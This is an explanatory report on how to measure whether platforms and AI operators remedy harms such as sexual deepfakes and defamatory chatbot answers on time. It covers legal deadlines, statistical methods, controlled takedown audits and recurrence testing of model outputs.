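In Keller's complaint to the directory, the measured time to remedy depends heavily on which event counts as the end. She filed on 19 March, and the directory has a 14-day limit.

| Event that stops the clock | Time since filing | Within 14 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic acknowledgement | Under an hour | Yes |
| First decision, a wrong rejection | 7 days | Yes |
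| Decision on the appeal | 21 days | No |
| First deletion of the false claim | 22 days | No |
| Deletion that lasted | 75 days | No |

If the directory opened a new case each time she contacted it, even the later events could look punctual. It decided her appeal within 14 days and dealt with her second complaint within 13, so its records would contain three cases closed on time. A researcher should link everything one person files about the same harm and measure the time to remedy from the first complaint.

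The start of the clock is just as easy to move. Suppose a platform has 48 hours to remove intimate images, and a woman reports a sexual deepfake of herself at 9 am on Monday. At 8 am on Wednesday the platform replies that it needs her signature, which she sends at 8 pm on Thursday. An employee accepts the request as valid at 10 am on Friday, and the platform removes the image at 10 am on Saturday.

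| Clock | Time | Within 48 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| From her first report | 121 hours | No |
| From her first report, minus the wait for her signature | 85 hours | No |
| From receipt of her signature | 38 hours | Yes |
| From acceptance of the request as valid | 24 hours | Yes |

The platform took 47 hours to tell her what was missing, and the last two clocks don't show that delay. An operator can fairly pause the clock while it waits for something it needs that only the claimant can supply. The EU's data protection authorities accept a similar pause when an organisation has to check someone's identity, if it asks promptly. With that pause, the platform took 85 hours. It should also publish the 121 hours, because people could see the image throughout.

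### Deadlines in December 2026

The last column of this table shows whether each law requires a reply, a decision or a remedy by the deadline. Most of these rules cover AI and non-AI cases alike.

| Law | Deadline | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours after receiving a valid request | Remedy: removal, and reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| India's IT Rules, as amended in February 2026: sexual images and impersonation, including morphed images | 2 hours after receiving a complaint | Remedy: reasonable and practicable measures to remove or block the content |
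| India's IT Rules: other user complaints | 24 hours to acknowledge; 7 days to resolve, or 36 hours for some removal requests | Reply, then decision |
| UK plan for intimate images, announced in February 2026 | 48 hours after a report | Remedy: removal |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 16 and 20: reports and internal complaints | No number; handling must be "timely" | Decision; the platform must reverse a mistaken one without undue delay |
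| Digital Services Act, Article 21: out-of-court disputes | 90 days after the body receives the complaint, or up to 180 for highly complex cases | Decision, which does not bind the platform |
| GDPR, Article 12: requests such as correction or deletion of personal data | One month after receipt, plus up to two more for complex or numerous requests | Reply stating what the organisation has done |
| UK Data Protection Act: complaints to organisations, since June 2026 | 30 days after receipt | Reply: an acknowledgement; the outcome must follow without undue delay |
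| EU AI Act, Article 85: complaints to a market surveillance authority | None | No individual remedy; the authority takes the complaint into account |
| EU AI Act, Article 86: explanations of certain decisions | None | Reply: an explanation |

The laws in the table set fixed deadlines for a remedy only for content such as intimate images and impersonation. If a chatbot defames someone or software stops their benefits, these laws set at most a deadline for a reply or a decision. The GDPR requires organisations to correct inaccurate personal data "without undue delay", but its one-month limit is for telling the person what the organisation has done.

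India's two-hour limit, down from 24 hours, is the shortest. The two hours start when the platform receives the complaint, with no separate test of whether it is valid. The same amendments set a three-hour limit for obeying removal orders from courts and the government, which harmed people cannot issue themselves. The UK government said it would legislate for its own 48-hour limit through the Crime and Policing Bill, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

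An organisation can easily meet a reply deadline without helping the person harmed. Keller's automatic acknowledgement would satisfy the UK's 30-day duty, but the organisation would still owe her an outcome. The Digital Services Act's 90-day limit binds the dispute settlement body, not the platform, so Appeals Centre Europe's average of 65 days is within the limit even when a platform ignores the ruling.

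### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Take It Down Act became US law on 19 May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. It covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It does not cover email or broadband services.

The 48 hours run from receipt of a valid request. According to the text in the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025), a request must be in writing and contain four things:

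- the signature, on paper or electronic, of the person depicted or someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that helps the platform establish this
- contact details

A report can contain all the information a platform needs and still not meet the Act's requirements for starting the 48-hour deadline. In May 2026, Indicator found that Instagram's in-app reporting menu showed US users a small note about making a more detailed report of intimate imagery, which led to a form outside the app. Someone who used only the ordinary menu may not have given a signature, and on a literal reading of the Act, the 48 hours would not have started without one. A platform could also object that the report contained too little about consent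 to meet the requirement for a good-faith statement.

The platform must remove the reported image and, within the same 48 hours, make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces these rules, tells platforms that victims do not have to report the duplicates. Time to remedy should therefore be measured until the last known copy is gone. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), it remains unclear what counts as reasonable efforts. The word "identical" may also exclude a cropped or recoloured version, which harms the victim just as much.

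It is not certain that the removal rules cover AI-generated images. The Act's criminal offences distinguish between "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but its removal rules mention only the first. A court could infer that Congress left forgeries out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The case for including them seems stronger, since the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction and the FTC guidance treats AI-made images as covered. The Act also does not define "publish", so a court might decide that sending an image to one person in a private message does not count.

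A platform that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Under general FTC law, each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation, so leaving one image up for ten days past the deadline could cost a platform $530,880. But the FTC would have to show that the platform failed to "reasonably comply", and an isolated miss may not be enough. The Act does not let victims sue platforms for missing the deadline, and it does not require platforms to publish how long removals take.

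Platforms nevertheless have a reason to keep the data a researcher would want. The FTC advises them to number each request and to tell the requester whether they removed the image and, if not, why. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* recommends recording when requests arrive, when removals happen and what the platform did to find copies. With those records, a platform could calculate every statistic below.

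### Enforcement so far

When the removal rules took effect on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already written to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*.

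On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. In the published template (FTC, 2026), the agency alleges that the recipient lacks a removal process and asks the company to contact it within 48 hours about a plan to comply. The agency says the letter is not a formal finding. The letters may still make a later penalty easier to obtain, because the FTC generally has to show that a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct broke the rule.

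These letters concern access, not speed. They also test how far the Act reaches, since a service that creates an image and gives it to one user may have no public copy to remove. The victim in such a case needs the image deleted from the user's phone, which a platform's removal form cannot do.

The Justice Department has acted against people who publish the images. By June 2026 it had announced a first conviction and another criminal case, and obtained a warrant to seize two domains that published forged intimate images, according to WilmerHale. None of these steps penalised a platform for missing the 48-hour limit. In September the FTC was still encouraging complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which is for people whose request had brought no removal or response after 48 hours.

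The FTC's guidance and warning letters don't give the number of complaints received. That number alone wouldn't show how often platforms miss the deadline. A thousand complaints could mean they miss one in a thousand or almost all, depending on how many requests they received. Many victims also won't know that the complaint website exists. The complaints would be more useful if the FTC published, for each platform, how many missed deadlines it had confirmed and how long the images had stayed up.

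Checking whether platforms meet these deadlines takes staff. According to Biometric Update's *FTC chief warns deepfake takedown law requires urgent infrastructure overhaul*, Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the FTC would need people trained to assess complaints and systems to track platforms that don't comply, while its budget stayed flat at $425.7 million. Advocates also worry that platforms disclose little about how they decide what to remove. Omny Miranda Martone, head of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, told Axios that the FTC might provide that transparency through a high-profile case (*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*).

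### Three on-time rates from the same requests

Even with an agreed way to time each request, a platform can calculate its on-time rate in several ways. Suppose it has received 100 valid requests under a 48-hour limit. On the day it compiles its figures, it has remedied 70 within 48 hours and 10 later. Another 12 are overdue and still open, and 8 are open but not yet due.

| Requests counted | Calculation | On-time rate |
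|---|---|---|
| Closed requests only | 70 ÷ 80 | 87.5% |
| Requests closed or overdue | 70 ÷ 92 | 76% |
| All requests | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |

The platform could have raised its 87.5% rate by neglecting late requests. If it had abandoned the 10 late requests instead of remedying them, it would have closed 70 requests, all on time, and the rate would be 100%. The 70% rate is unfair to the platform because it counts 8 requests as failures while there is still time to meet the deadline.

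The 76% is much closer to the truth but slightly too high. Some of the 70 successes may have arrived only yesterday, while requests that arrived at the same time and are still open are left out. To avoid this, the platform can take every request that arrived in May and calculate the rate at least 48 hours after the month ends. By then, each request has either met the deadline or missed it.

Waiting is a bigger drawback when the limit is 90 days, or when the law sets no limit and the researcher wants to know how long a remedy usually takes. The calculation then has to include requests that are still open.

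### Using requests that are still open

The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method in 1958 for estimating how long something takes when some cases haven't finished. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Similarly, a request still open after 30 hours will take at least 30 hours.

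The Kaplan-Meier estimate moves forward through time and stops whenever a remedy takes effect. At each stop, it uses only the requests that were still open and had been under observation for that long:

share still waiting = previous share still waiting × (1 − requests remedied at this point ÷ requests open just before it)

Suppose that the platform's 80 remedies each took effect 12, 24, 48, 72 or 120 hours after filing. Of the 8 open requests that are not yet due, four are 18 hours old and four are 30 hours old. Of the 12 overdue requests, six are 96 hours old and six are 240 hours old.

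| Hours since filing | Open just before | Remedied | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 30 | 70.0% |
| 24 | 66 | 24 | 44.5% |
| 48 | 38 | 16 | 25.8% |
| 72 | 22 | 6 | 18.8% |
| 120 | 10 | 4 | 11.3% |

At 24 hours, for example, the calculation uses 66 requests, because the platform had already remedied 30 of the 100 and another four are only 18 hours old, so their status at 24 hours is unknown. Of the 66, 42 remained open. Multiplying the 70% that were open just before 24 hours by 42 ÷ 66 gives an estimated 44.5% still open. By 48 hours, the estimated share with a remedy is 74.2%, below the 76% because the method corrects for the recent successes.

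The estimate assumes that requests still open will be resolved at the same rate as others that reached the same age. This assumption is reasonable if they are open only because they arrived recently. It fails if the platform has fallen behind, for example after a surge of requests, because new requests will then take longer than old ones did. The last rows are also less certain than the first, since the step at 120 hours is based on only ten requests.

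A valid request that the platform wrongly rejects should stay in the calculation as still waiting until a remedy arrives or the researcher stops counting. Dropping it at the moment of rejection, as if it were open but too recent to judge, would assume that the person still had the same chance of a remedy as everyone else, although the platform has stopped working on the case. Quick wrongful rejections would then make the platform's time to remedy look shorter than it is. Invalid requests do not belong in the calculation. A platform can separate the two by blind re-review of a sample of rejected requests, the same method that gives the wrongful rejection rate.

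### Why the slowest cases matter more than the median

Companies that publish response times often give the median, the time within which half the cases end. In the example, the median is 24 hours, half the legal limit. It would be the same if the platform had never helped the people still waiting after 24 hours, so it doesn't show what happened to them.

The 90th percentile is the time by which nine in ten people have their remedy. Among the 80 closed requests it is 72 hours, which looks like a delay of one day. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is more than ten days, because 11.3% of people are still waiting after 120 hours and no further remedies appear in the data up to 240 hours. The closed requests give a shorter time because the slowest cases haven't closed.

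The slowest cases may have something in common: the claimant has no account, writes in a language few of the staff read, or is a victim whose perpetrator claims they consented. Calculating the 90th percentile separately by language, type of harm and whether the claimant has an account would show who waits longest. A platform that speeds up only the easy cases will lower its median time to remedy but not its 90th percentile.

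The 90th percentile can also miss neglected requests, since a platform could ignore the last 5% forever without changing it. Publishing the number of requests still open after 30 days would reveal them. A small platform should also combine several months of data, because with 100 requests the 90th percentile depends on about ten people.

### Whether short deadlines improve results

Speed matters for content that spreads. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled how posts attract further posts and how much of that activity a platform would prevent by removing a post after a given delay. In their model, removal can reduce harm from the most harmful content even on a fast network such as Twitter. The result concerns viral posts, so it applies better to a deepfake of a politician than to one that pupils pass around a single school.

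Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 generally gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and seven days for other illegal ones, with fines for platforms that failed to handle complaints properly. Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* that posts became less hateful afterwards and that anti-refugee hate crimes fell more in places with heavier far-right use of social media. This is encouraging, but they studied the law as a whole, so the fines may have mattered more than the deadlines. They also measured hatred in general, not whether individual victims got a remedy.

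The main objection to short deadlines is that rushed reviewers will decide badly. France's Constitutional Council accepted this argument in June 2020, when it struck down a rule that gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content. It reasoned that heavy penalties and a short deadline would lead platforms to remove reported posts whether or not they were illegal. This was a prediction about incentives, since the rule had never taken effect.

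Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the US law "a weapon of mass censorship". The incentives that Riana Pfefferkorn described to Indicator do encourage companies to remove too much. The immunity for good-faith mistakes applies only if the circumstances made the image appear unlawful, but WilmerHale tells clients that the immunity supports prompt action in close cases, so the legal advice companies receive already reflects the incentive. Researchers can use controlled reports to test how often companies remove lawful images as a result.

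Haste can also lead to wrongful rejections, which get less attention in this debate. The removal duty applies only to valid requests, so a reviewer with a long queue can clear it by rejecting requests that lack a signature or a detail about consent. Faster handling can accompany worse results, as when US credit bureaus closed complaints much sooner but gave relief far less often. However, their strict screening probably explains both changes, and no new deadline caused the speedup.

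India's amendments are a better test, because cutting the limit from 24 hours to two should change the results quickly if deadlines matter. A researcher with access to a platform's files could compare complaints from India before and after 20 February 2026, when the new limit took effect, with complaints about the same kinds of images in a country whose rules did not change. If the shorter limit works, the 90th percentile time to remedy should fall in India but not in the other country, while the wrongful rejection rate stays the same. If reviewers are rushing, the wrongful rejection rate and the number of removals the platform later reverses should both rise.

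For images, a platform can avoid much of the conflict between speed and care by hiding a reported image within hours, then taking a few days to decide whether to delete or restore it. If the image is lawful, the person who posted it loses a few days of visibility, which is usually a smaller harm than a few days of exposure for a victim. Some US benefit programmes also protect people while a decision is pending. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, generally continues existing services during an appeal if the person files it before the cut takes effect. Operators that use temporary measures should report the time to the temporary measure separately from the time to the final remedy, because hiding an image within two hours does not remedy the harm if the operator restores it by mistake a week later.

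## Testing takedown systems with controlled reports

Only the operator has the files needed to calculate a wrongful rejection rate or a time to remedy. Outsiders can get some of this information with controlled reports, which are complaints that researchers file about material they made for the purpose. The researchers know that each complaint is valid, when they sent it, and when the material disappeared, so they need no help from the platform.

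### The audit of X

In 2024, a team led from the University of Michigan tested two ways of getting a sexual deepfake removed from X (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*). They compared a report under X's policy against non-consensual nudity with a copyright notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that obliges platforms to remove infringing copies promptly. The paper came out as a preprint in September 2024 and is in the programme of CSCW 2026, a computing conference. Its lead author, Li Qiwei, also led the interviews with 13 victims that an earlier section describes.

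The team generated one nude image of each of five fictional white women who looked to be in their mid-20s to mid-30s. It set up ten almost identical X accounts and posted all five images from each, for a total of 50 posts. The team then waited at least ten days to see whether X would find the images by itself, and all 50 posts stayed up.

The researchers reported the posts of five accounts as non-consensual nudity and those of the other five as copyright infringement, so each image appeared five times in each group. They filed the reports from accounts that posed as the women in the pictures. The two messages were as similar as possible, but the copyright one needed extra legal statements because a short version had failed in a trial run. They then watched the posts for three weeks.

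| | Copyright | Non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Consequences for the posting accounts | Temporary suspension and an email | None |

X's nudity policy promised immediate and permanent suspension for anyone who originally posted such images.

The copyright reports also went in about a week later than the others and contained more information, including a street address, but neither difference is likely to explain a split of 25 to 0. The posts had a median of seven views, and X may react differently to an image that thousands of people have seen.

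The reason the copyright reports worked is less certain. In Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, a University of Michigan news article, Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. But a copyright notice may also be easier to process, because the platform can rely on a formal statement of ownership and doesn't have to judge consent. In *There is literally zero funding* (2026), an organisation that professionally reports illegal content to platforms gave a similar explanation for its high success rate, saying that intellectual property cases are "a little more black and white". The Take It Down Act adds legal pressure to nudity reports, but platforms still have to judge consent. If Li is right, removals on X should have risen sharply since the Act's 48-hour rule took effect in May 2026.

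No controlled test from after that date seems to have been published. The 0% figure therefore describes X before the law applied, not its current performance.

### What 25 reports can prove

A result of 0 out of 25 does not mean that X never removes anything. If X removed a small share of such images, 25 reports could all fail by bad luck. The usual way to express this is an exact 95% interval, whose upper end is the highest true rate that would still produce no removals at least 2.5% of the time:

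highest plausible removal rate = 1 − 0.025^(1 ÷ number of reports)

With 25 reports, the audit is consistent with a true removal rate of up to about 14%. By the same calculation, the 25 successful copyright reports are consistent with a true rate as low as 86%.

The formula treats the 25 reports as separate decisions, which they may not have been. X removed all the copyright-reported copies of each woman's image within minutes of each other, as if one person or program had handled them together. If X made only five decisions on the nudity reports, the highest plausible removal rate is 52%. Even with only five decisions per route, the difference between the routes is unlikely to be due to chance. If the route made no difference, the probability that all five removals would be on the same route is 2 in 252, or less than 1%.

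Li and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 34 reports in total to detect a fairly large difference between the routes. Smaller differences take many more. To compare two channels, a researcher can use this approximation, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

reports per channel = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the removal rates the researcher expects. The table gives the numbers for some typical questions.

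| Purpose of the test | Reports needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a removal rate near 50% to within ten points | 97 |
| Show that a platform removes at least 95% of valid reports, if every test succeeds | 72 |
| Detect a difference between 60% and 80% | 79 per channel |
| Detect a difference between 80% and 90% | 197 per channel |

The second row would suit a test of the 48-hour rule. A single late removal among the 72 would lower the rate the test can demonstrate from 95% to about 92.5%. Each report should also concern a different image, posted and reported by different accounts, because 72 reports about six images might lead to only six decisions.

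Even a large test covers only the kinds of cases it imitates. Li and colleagues made their fictional victims young white women to keep bias in X's handling from affecting the comparison, so the audit can't show whether X treats other victims worse. Unlike many real victims, the fictional ones also had the exact link to every post and filled in the form correctly.

### Other ways of counting removals

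Controlled tests are rare, and most published removal rates come from reports about real content. Under the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, the European Commission has had anti-hate organisations report posts to large platforms over several weeks and record what happened. Platforms removed 71% of the reported posts in 2020 and about 64% in 2022. The exercise did not focus on AI outputs. The organisations believed the posts were illegal, but no independent reviewer checked, so the results don't show whether platforms were wrong to leave a post up. The organisations sent some reports through the ordinary channel and others through channels reserved for trusted organisations, so any gap between the results shows how much worse unknown claimants fare.

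Removal rates can also come from public bodies that act for victims. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order a service to remove an intimate image, and a state centre in South Korea asks websites to delete such images on victims' behalf. Their staff know whom to contact and can ask again when a site doesn't answer, so these rates measure what victims can achieve with expert help, which is probably more than they would achieve alone. The rates also leave out victims who never asked for that help.

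*Binge, Bot, Repeat* (Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a study of film piracy on the messaging service Telegram, shows how much the results of a takedown test depend on the definition of removal. AI did not cause the harm in this case. The team reported to Telegram 1,101 channels that shared copyrighted video, alerted some of the film companies affected, and checked the channels for up to two weeks after each report.

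| What counts as a removal | Channels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram confirmed that it had taken the channel down | 309 | 28% |
| The channel became inaccessible | 524 | 48% |
| The channel became inaccessible, or at least some of its posts came down | 619 to 700 | 56% to 64% |

The last row is a range because two groups of channels with deleted posts may overlap. Owners may have closed some of the 215 channels whose closures were unconfirmed, although Gyawali and colleagues think this unlikely because piracy channels often last for years. A comparison group of similar, unreported channels would have settled the question. The X audit had a simple version of this check because its images were up for ten days or more without being reported.

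Gyawali and colleagues also found that more evidence may help. Telegram removed a median of 31.4% of the reported posts for film companies that valued detailed reports, compared with 12.7% for those that wanted only a link. This comparison covers only channels where Telegram had not confirmed action. The two sets of companies may also differ in other ways, such as how hard they fight piracy themselves.

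Platforms' own data are harder to turn into a removal rate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) points out that in reports under the Digital Services Act, one notice may cover several items and several notices may cover one item, so dividing removals by notices can give a meaningless figure. Trusted flaggers, the organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise under that law, had trouble recognising their own work in the EU's database of moderation decisions. One told the interviewers for *There is literally zero funding* that the data did "not reflect reality". Another said platforms had rejected certain reports of illegal content because the content did not break their terms of service.

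### Copies and re-uploads

Removing a reported image can leave identical copies online. In a trial before the main audit, Li and colleagues reported one of two identical images, and X left the other up, even when the same account had posted both. In the main audit, X deleted 25 copies of the five images after the copyright reports but left up 25 identical copies that the team had also reported.

The Take It Down Act now requires platforms to look for identical copies. They can do this by computing a digital fingerprint of each image and comparing new uploads with it. Li and colleagues note that people can defeat such matching by editing the picture. People can also make another picture with an AI image generator. In the abusive Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues examined, users mostly asked for changes to an existing photo, such as more revealing clothes (60.4% of cases) or a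 different pose (20.2%). Every change produces a new file that the previous one's fingerprint may not match.

Controlled reports can also test whether a removed image stays down. Once a platform has removed a test image, the researchers upload it again from another account, along with a cropped version and a recoloured one. They then record whether the platform blocks each upload, removes it later or leaves it up. The result for the identical file is relevant to whether the platform meets its legal duty, and the other two show how easily someone can evade removal by altering the image.

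When an image has many copies, platforms can also have a high removal rate while most victims still have a copy online. Suppose that 100 women each find and report 12 copies of a deepfake, and that each reported copy has a 90% chance of being removed, independent of the others. The chance that all 12 copies of one woman's image come down is 0.9^12, or 28%. Platforms would remove about 1,080 of the 1,200 reported copies, but about 72 of the 100 women would still have at least one copy online.

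### Moves to other sites

When a site closes or starts enforcing its rules, its users can go elsewhere. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepFakes. That site became one of the largest of its kind and shut down on 5 May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act.

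Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on the anonymous forum 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B to avoid advertising them. For each section with deepfakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the two events. They used this average to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been over the following 23 weeks without the events.

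Activity did not fall below the predictions overall. Site A's deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than predicted, and Site B's section for AI-generated images had 103 more. Two other sections of Site B, for fakes and celebrities, did not change significantly. 4chan's board for adult requests had almost 3,300 more posts a week than predicted. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes, and most seemed to concern private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

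There is strong evidence that closing one site didn't reduce activity on the others, but weaker evidence that the events caused the increase. On Site A the rise began in March, before either event. On 4chan the result was not statistically significant at the 5% level because there were too few comparison boards. Image generators also improved during 2025, which would raise deepfake activity but not posts in the other sections. The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to obey the 48-hour rule, so the study measured how people reacted to the prospect of a law and did not test its removal duty.

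That duty may do little on some of these sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no way to request a removal on Site A. Site B seems to honour requests and lists more than 700 people and companies whose material it won't host. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could act on a complaint. A platform's removal rate doesn't show what happens on other sites. To measure displacement, researchers need to recruit a sample of consenting victims and regularly search for their images across many sites, including those that ignore complaints.

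### The work left to victims

The law mostly leaves this searching to the person in the picture. Li told Hindi that victims must find the abusive material, document it, report it, check what happens and start again when it reappears on another site. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) compared the reporting processes of seven large platforms and found that most were burdensome and lacked transparency and follow-through.

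DMCA notices were the most effective route in the X audit, but also the most demanding. Only the copyright owner, usually the person who took the photo, can file one. The notice requires a full name and street address, which X passes to the person who posted the image, so a woman who uses this route against a former partner may be telling him where she now lives.

Operators and regulators can measure this burden by dividing the number of reports by the number of people whose images are all gone. In the example of the 100 women, 1,200 reports for 28 people is about 43 reports for each person fully helped. If platforms found the copies themselves after one report, the figure could approach one. Operators and regulators can also ask a sample of victims to log the hours they spend searching, because looking through pornographic sites for pictures of oneself is distressing even when it turns up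 nothing.

### Wrongful removals

A platform could pass every test so far by deleting whatever anyone reports. Critics of the Take It Down Act expect something close to this because the Act combines fines with immunity for good-faith removals. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls the removal rules "extremely abusable". Its author expects queer and trans people and sex workers to suffer most, but accepts that the rules could do a lot of good for victims, and wants platforms to publish figures on their removals under the Act. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* supports stronger protection for victims but warns that takedown systems attract abusive requests.

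The X audit accidentally produced some evidence on this point. US copyright law generally doesn't protect images that AI generates without a human author, so the audit's 25 copyright claims were probably invalid. X accepted all of them. It had little reason to doubt the claims, and removal would have been the right outcome for a real victim. But the same trust would let a stranger remove a lawful picture by claiming to own it.

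Invalid test reports can measure this error directly. Researchers post lawful material with the consent of everyone involved, such as a photo of a nude painting, a picture of a clothed adult, or an adult model's own nude on a site that permits them, as X has since 2024. They then report it through the channel for intimate images and count the removals. Suppose that they send 80 valid and 80 invalid reports to each of two platforms:

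| | Valid reports that led to removal | Invalid reports that led to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 76 (95%) | 60 (75%) |
| Platform B | 68 (85%) | 8 (10%) |

A test with only valid reports would rank Platform A higher. Including invalid reports as well shows that Platform A removes most of what people report and hardly examines the reports. Platform B fails more victims, but fixing that should not require it to copy Platform A. Running the test on the same platform before and after a new deadline would show whether the deadline increased wrongful removals. The researchers should also appeal each wrongful removal and time the restoration. The DMCA gives the person who posted the material a formal way to object, but the Take It Down Act has no equivalent.

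A researcher can submit an invalid report without lying, by stating that she is not the person in the picture and has no authority to act for them. A careful reviewer should reject such a report, so submitting one tests whether anyone reads the form. However, this test understates how easily the system can be abused, because a malicious claimant would lie convincingly.

### Legal and ethical limits

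Test images must not show real people. Image generators sometimes reproduce faces from their training data, so Li and colleagues ran each picture through facial recognition software and several reverse image searches, and used only the pictures without a match. Everyone shown must also clearly be an adult. In many countries it is a crime to make a sexual image that appears to show a child, even with AI, and researchers have no general exemption. Testing the channels for reporting child abuse material is therefore a job for the police or for bodies legally permitted to handle it.

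Li and colleagues limited the harm to bystanders by using new accounts with few followers. They chose X partly because it has no volunteer moderators who would have to look at the images. Their 25 copyright notices added little to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year. They also acknowledge that the model they used may have been trained on pictures of people who never consented, a problem that precautions in the test cannot fix.

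The review board at the researchers' university classified the study as "not regulated" because it involved no human subjects. The researchers took this as a sign that review boards alone do not provide enough ethical guidance for this kind of work. A team planning a similar test could ask victims' organisations and a lawyer to review the design as well.

Clean-up should be part of that design. The main text of the audit doesn't mention deleting the 25 images that X left online. Under a better protocol, the team would delete every remaining post by a set date and keep a fingerprint of each image to search for copies that others have reposted.

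The hardest legal problem is that a researcher posing as a fictional woman can't truthfully provide the signature and good-faith statement that the Take It Down Act requires in a report. US courts have sided with researchers who created fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, but that dispute was about breaking a website's terms, not about false statements in a legal notice. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from anyone who frequently sends clearly unfounded ones despite a warning. The safest arrangement is for a regulator to run the test, or for a platform to agree to one in advance without knowing when the reports will arrive or which accounts will send them.

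## Checking whether a harmful AI output comes back

A platform that has removed an image can check whether someone uploads the file again. A language model's answer leaves no such file to delete, because the model generates each answer anew by choosing words according to probabilities. The same question can therefore get a true answer one time and a false one the next, and deleting a saved conversation doesn't make the model less likely to repeat the false claim. If a claimant asks again and gets a correct answer, that shows only that the false one doesn't appear every time.

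In LG München I (2026), a publishing house won an injunction against Google over AI Overviews. According to the written judgment, an overview on 20 January 2026 linked the publisher to subscription scams, and another six days later added that it billed people based on phone calls that had never taken place. The publisher's lawyers warned Google on 2 February, but the publisher says a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. A handful of searches can't show whether Google had removed the cause or the false text had only become rarer.

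### Finding the cause

The right fix depends on where the false statement comes from. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Vienna privacy organisation noyb filed on his behalf, nobody has accused Holmen of a crime. But the answer gave his real home town and the right number of sons. The model probably pieced the story together from patterns in its training data, not from a document that contained it.

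The Munich error arose when Google's system combined web pages it had retrieved. The source it listed first was a law firm's warning about a different company, and none of the linked pages connected that company with the publisher. Harmful output from image generators usually comes from a missing safeguard, which lets the generator carry out a request it should have refused.

A developer can ask the system the same questions with web search on and off to tell a fault in the model from a fault in retrieval. If the false claim appears only with search on, it comes from the retrieved pages or from the way the model combines them.

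### How the fixes fail

The quickest fix is an output filter, which is software that stops any answer containing a certain name or claim. A filter for "Ruth Keller" can miss "R. Keller", her name in another alphabet, or an answer that describes her only as the physiotherapist on a particular street. It also blocks true statements that name her or anyone who shares her name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely linked to a bribery scandal. It also broke off at "David Mayer", a name many people share, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* adds that blocking prompts by name doesn't scale.

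Correcting a retrieved source works if the source is wrong. It would not have helped in Munich, because the law firm's warning was about another company and the publisher had no reason to ask for a change. Uncorrected copies of a page may also remain elsewhere, and publicity creates new pages. A search for Holmen's name will now probably find articles that repeat the murder story in order to debunk it.

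A developer can also change the model by retraining it on different data or by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting the finished model with extra examples. Retraining is expensive, and the training data may contain no false document to remove. Fine-tuning may correct the answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", but the model may still name him when asked about Norwegian fathers who killed their children. The next model may also lack the correction unless the developer applies it again.

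A new safeguard, such as a rule against undressing people in photographs, protects everyone, not only the person who complained. But users will look for wording that gets past it, and a strict rule also blocks lawful requests.

### Running a recurrence test

A recurrence test measures how often the harmful output appears before and after a fix:

1. Write prompts that people might plausibly use, including direct questions, leading questions, follow-ups, misspellings and other languages.
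2. Run them before the fix, and save each answer with the model version and settings.
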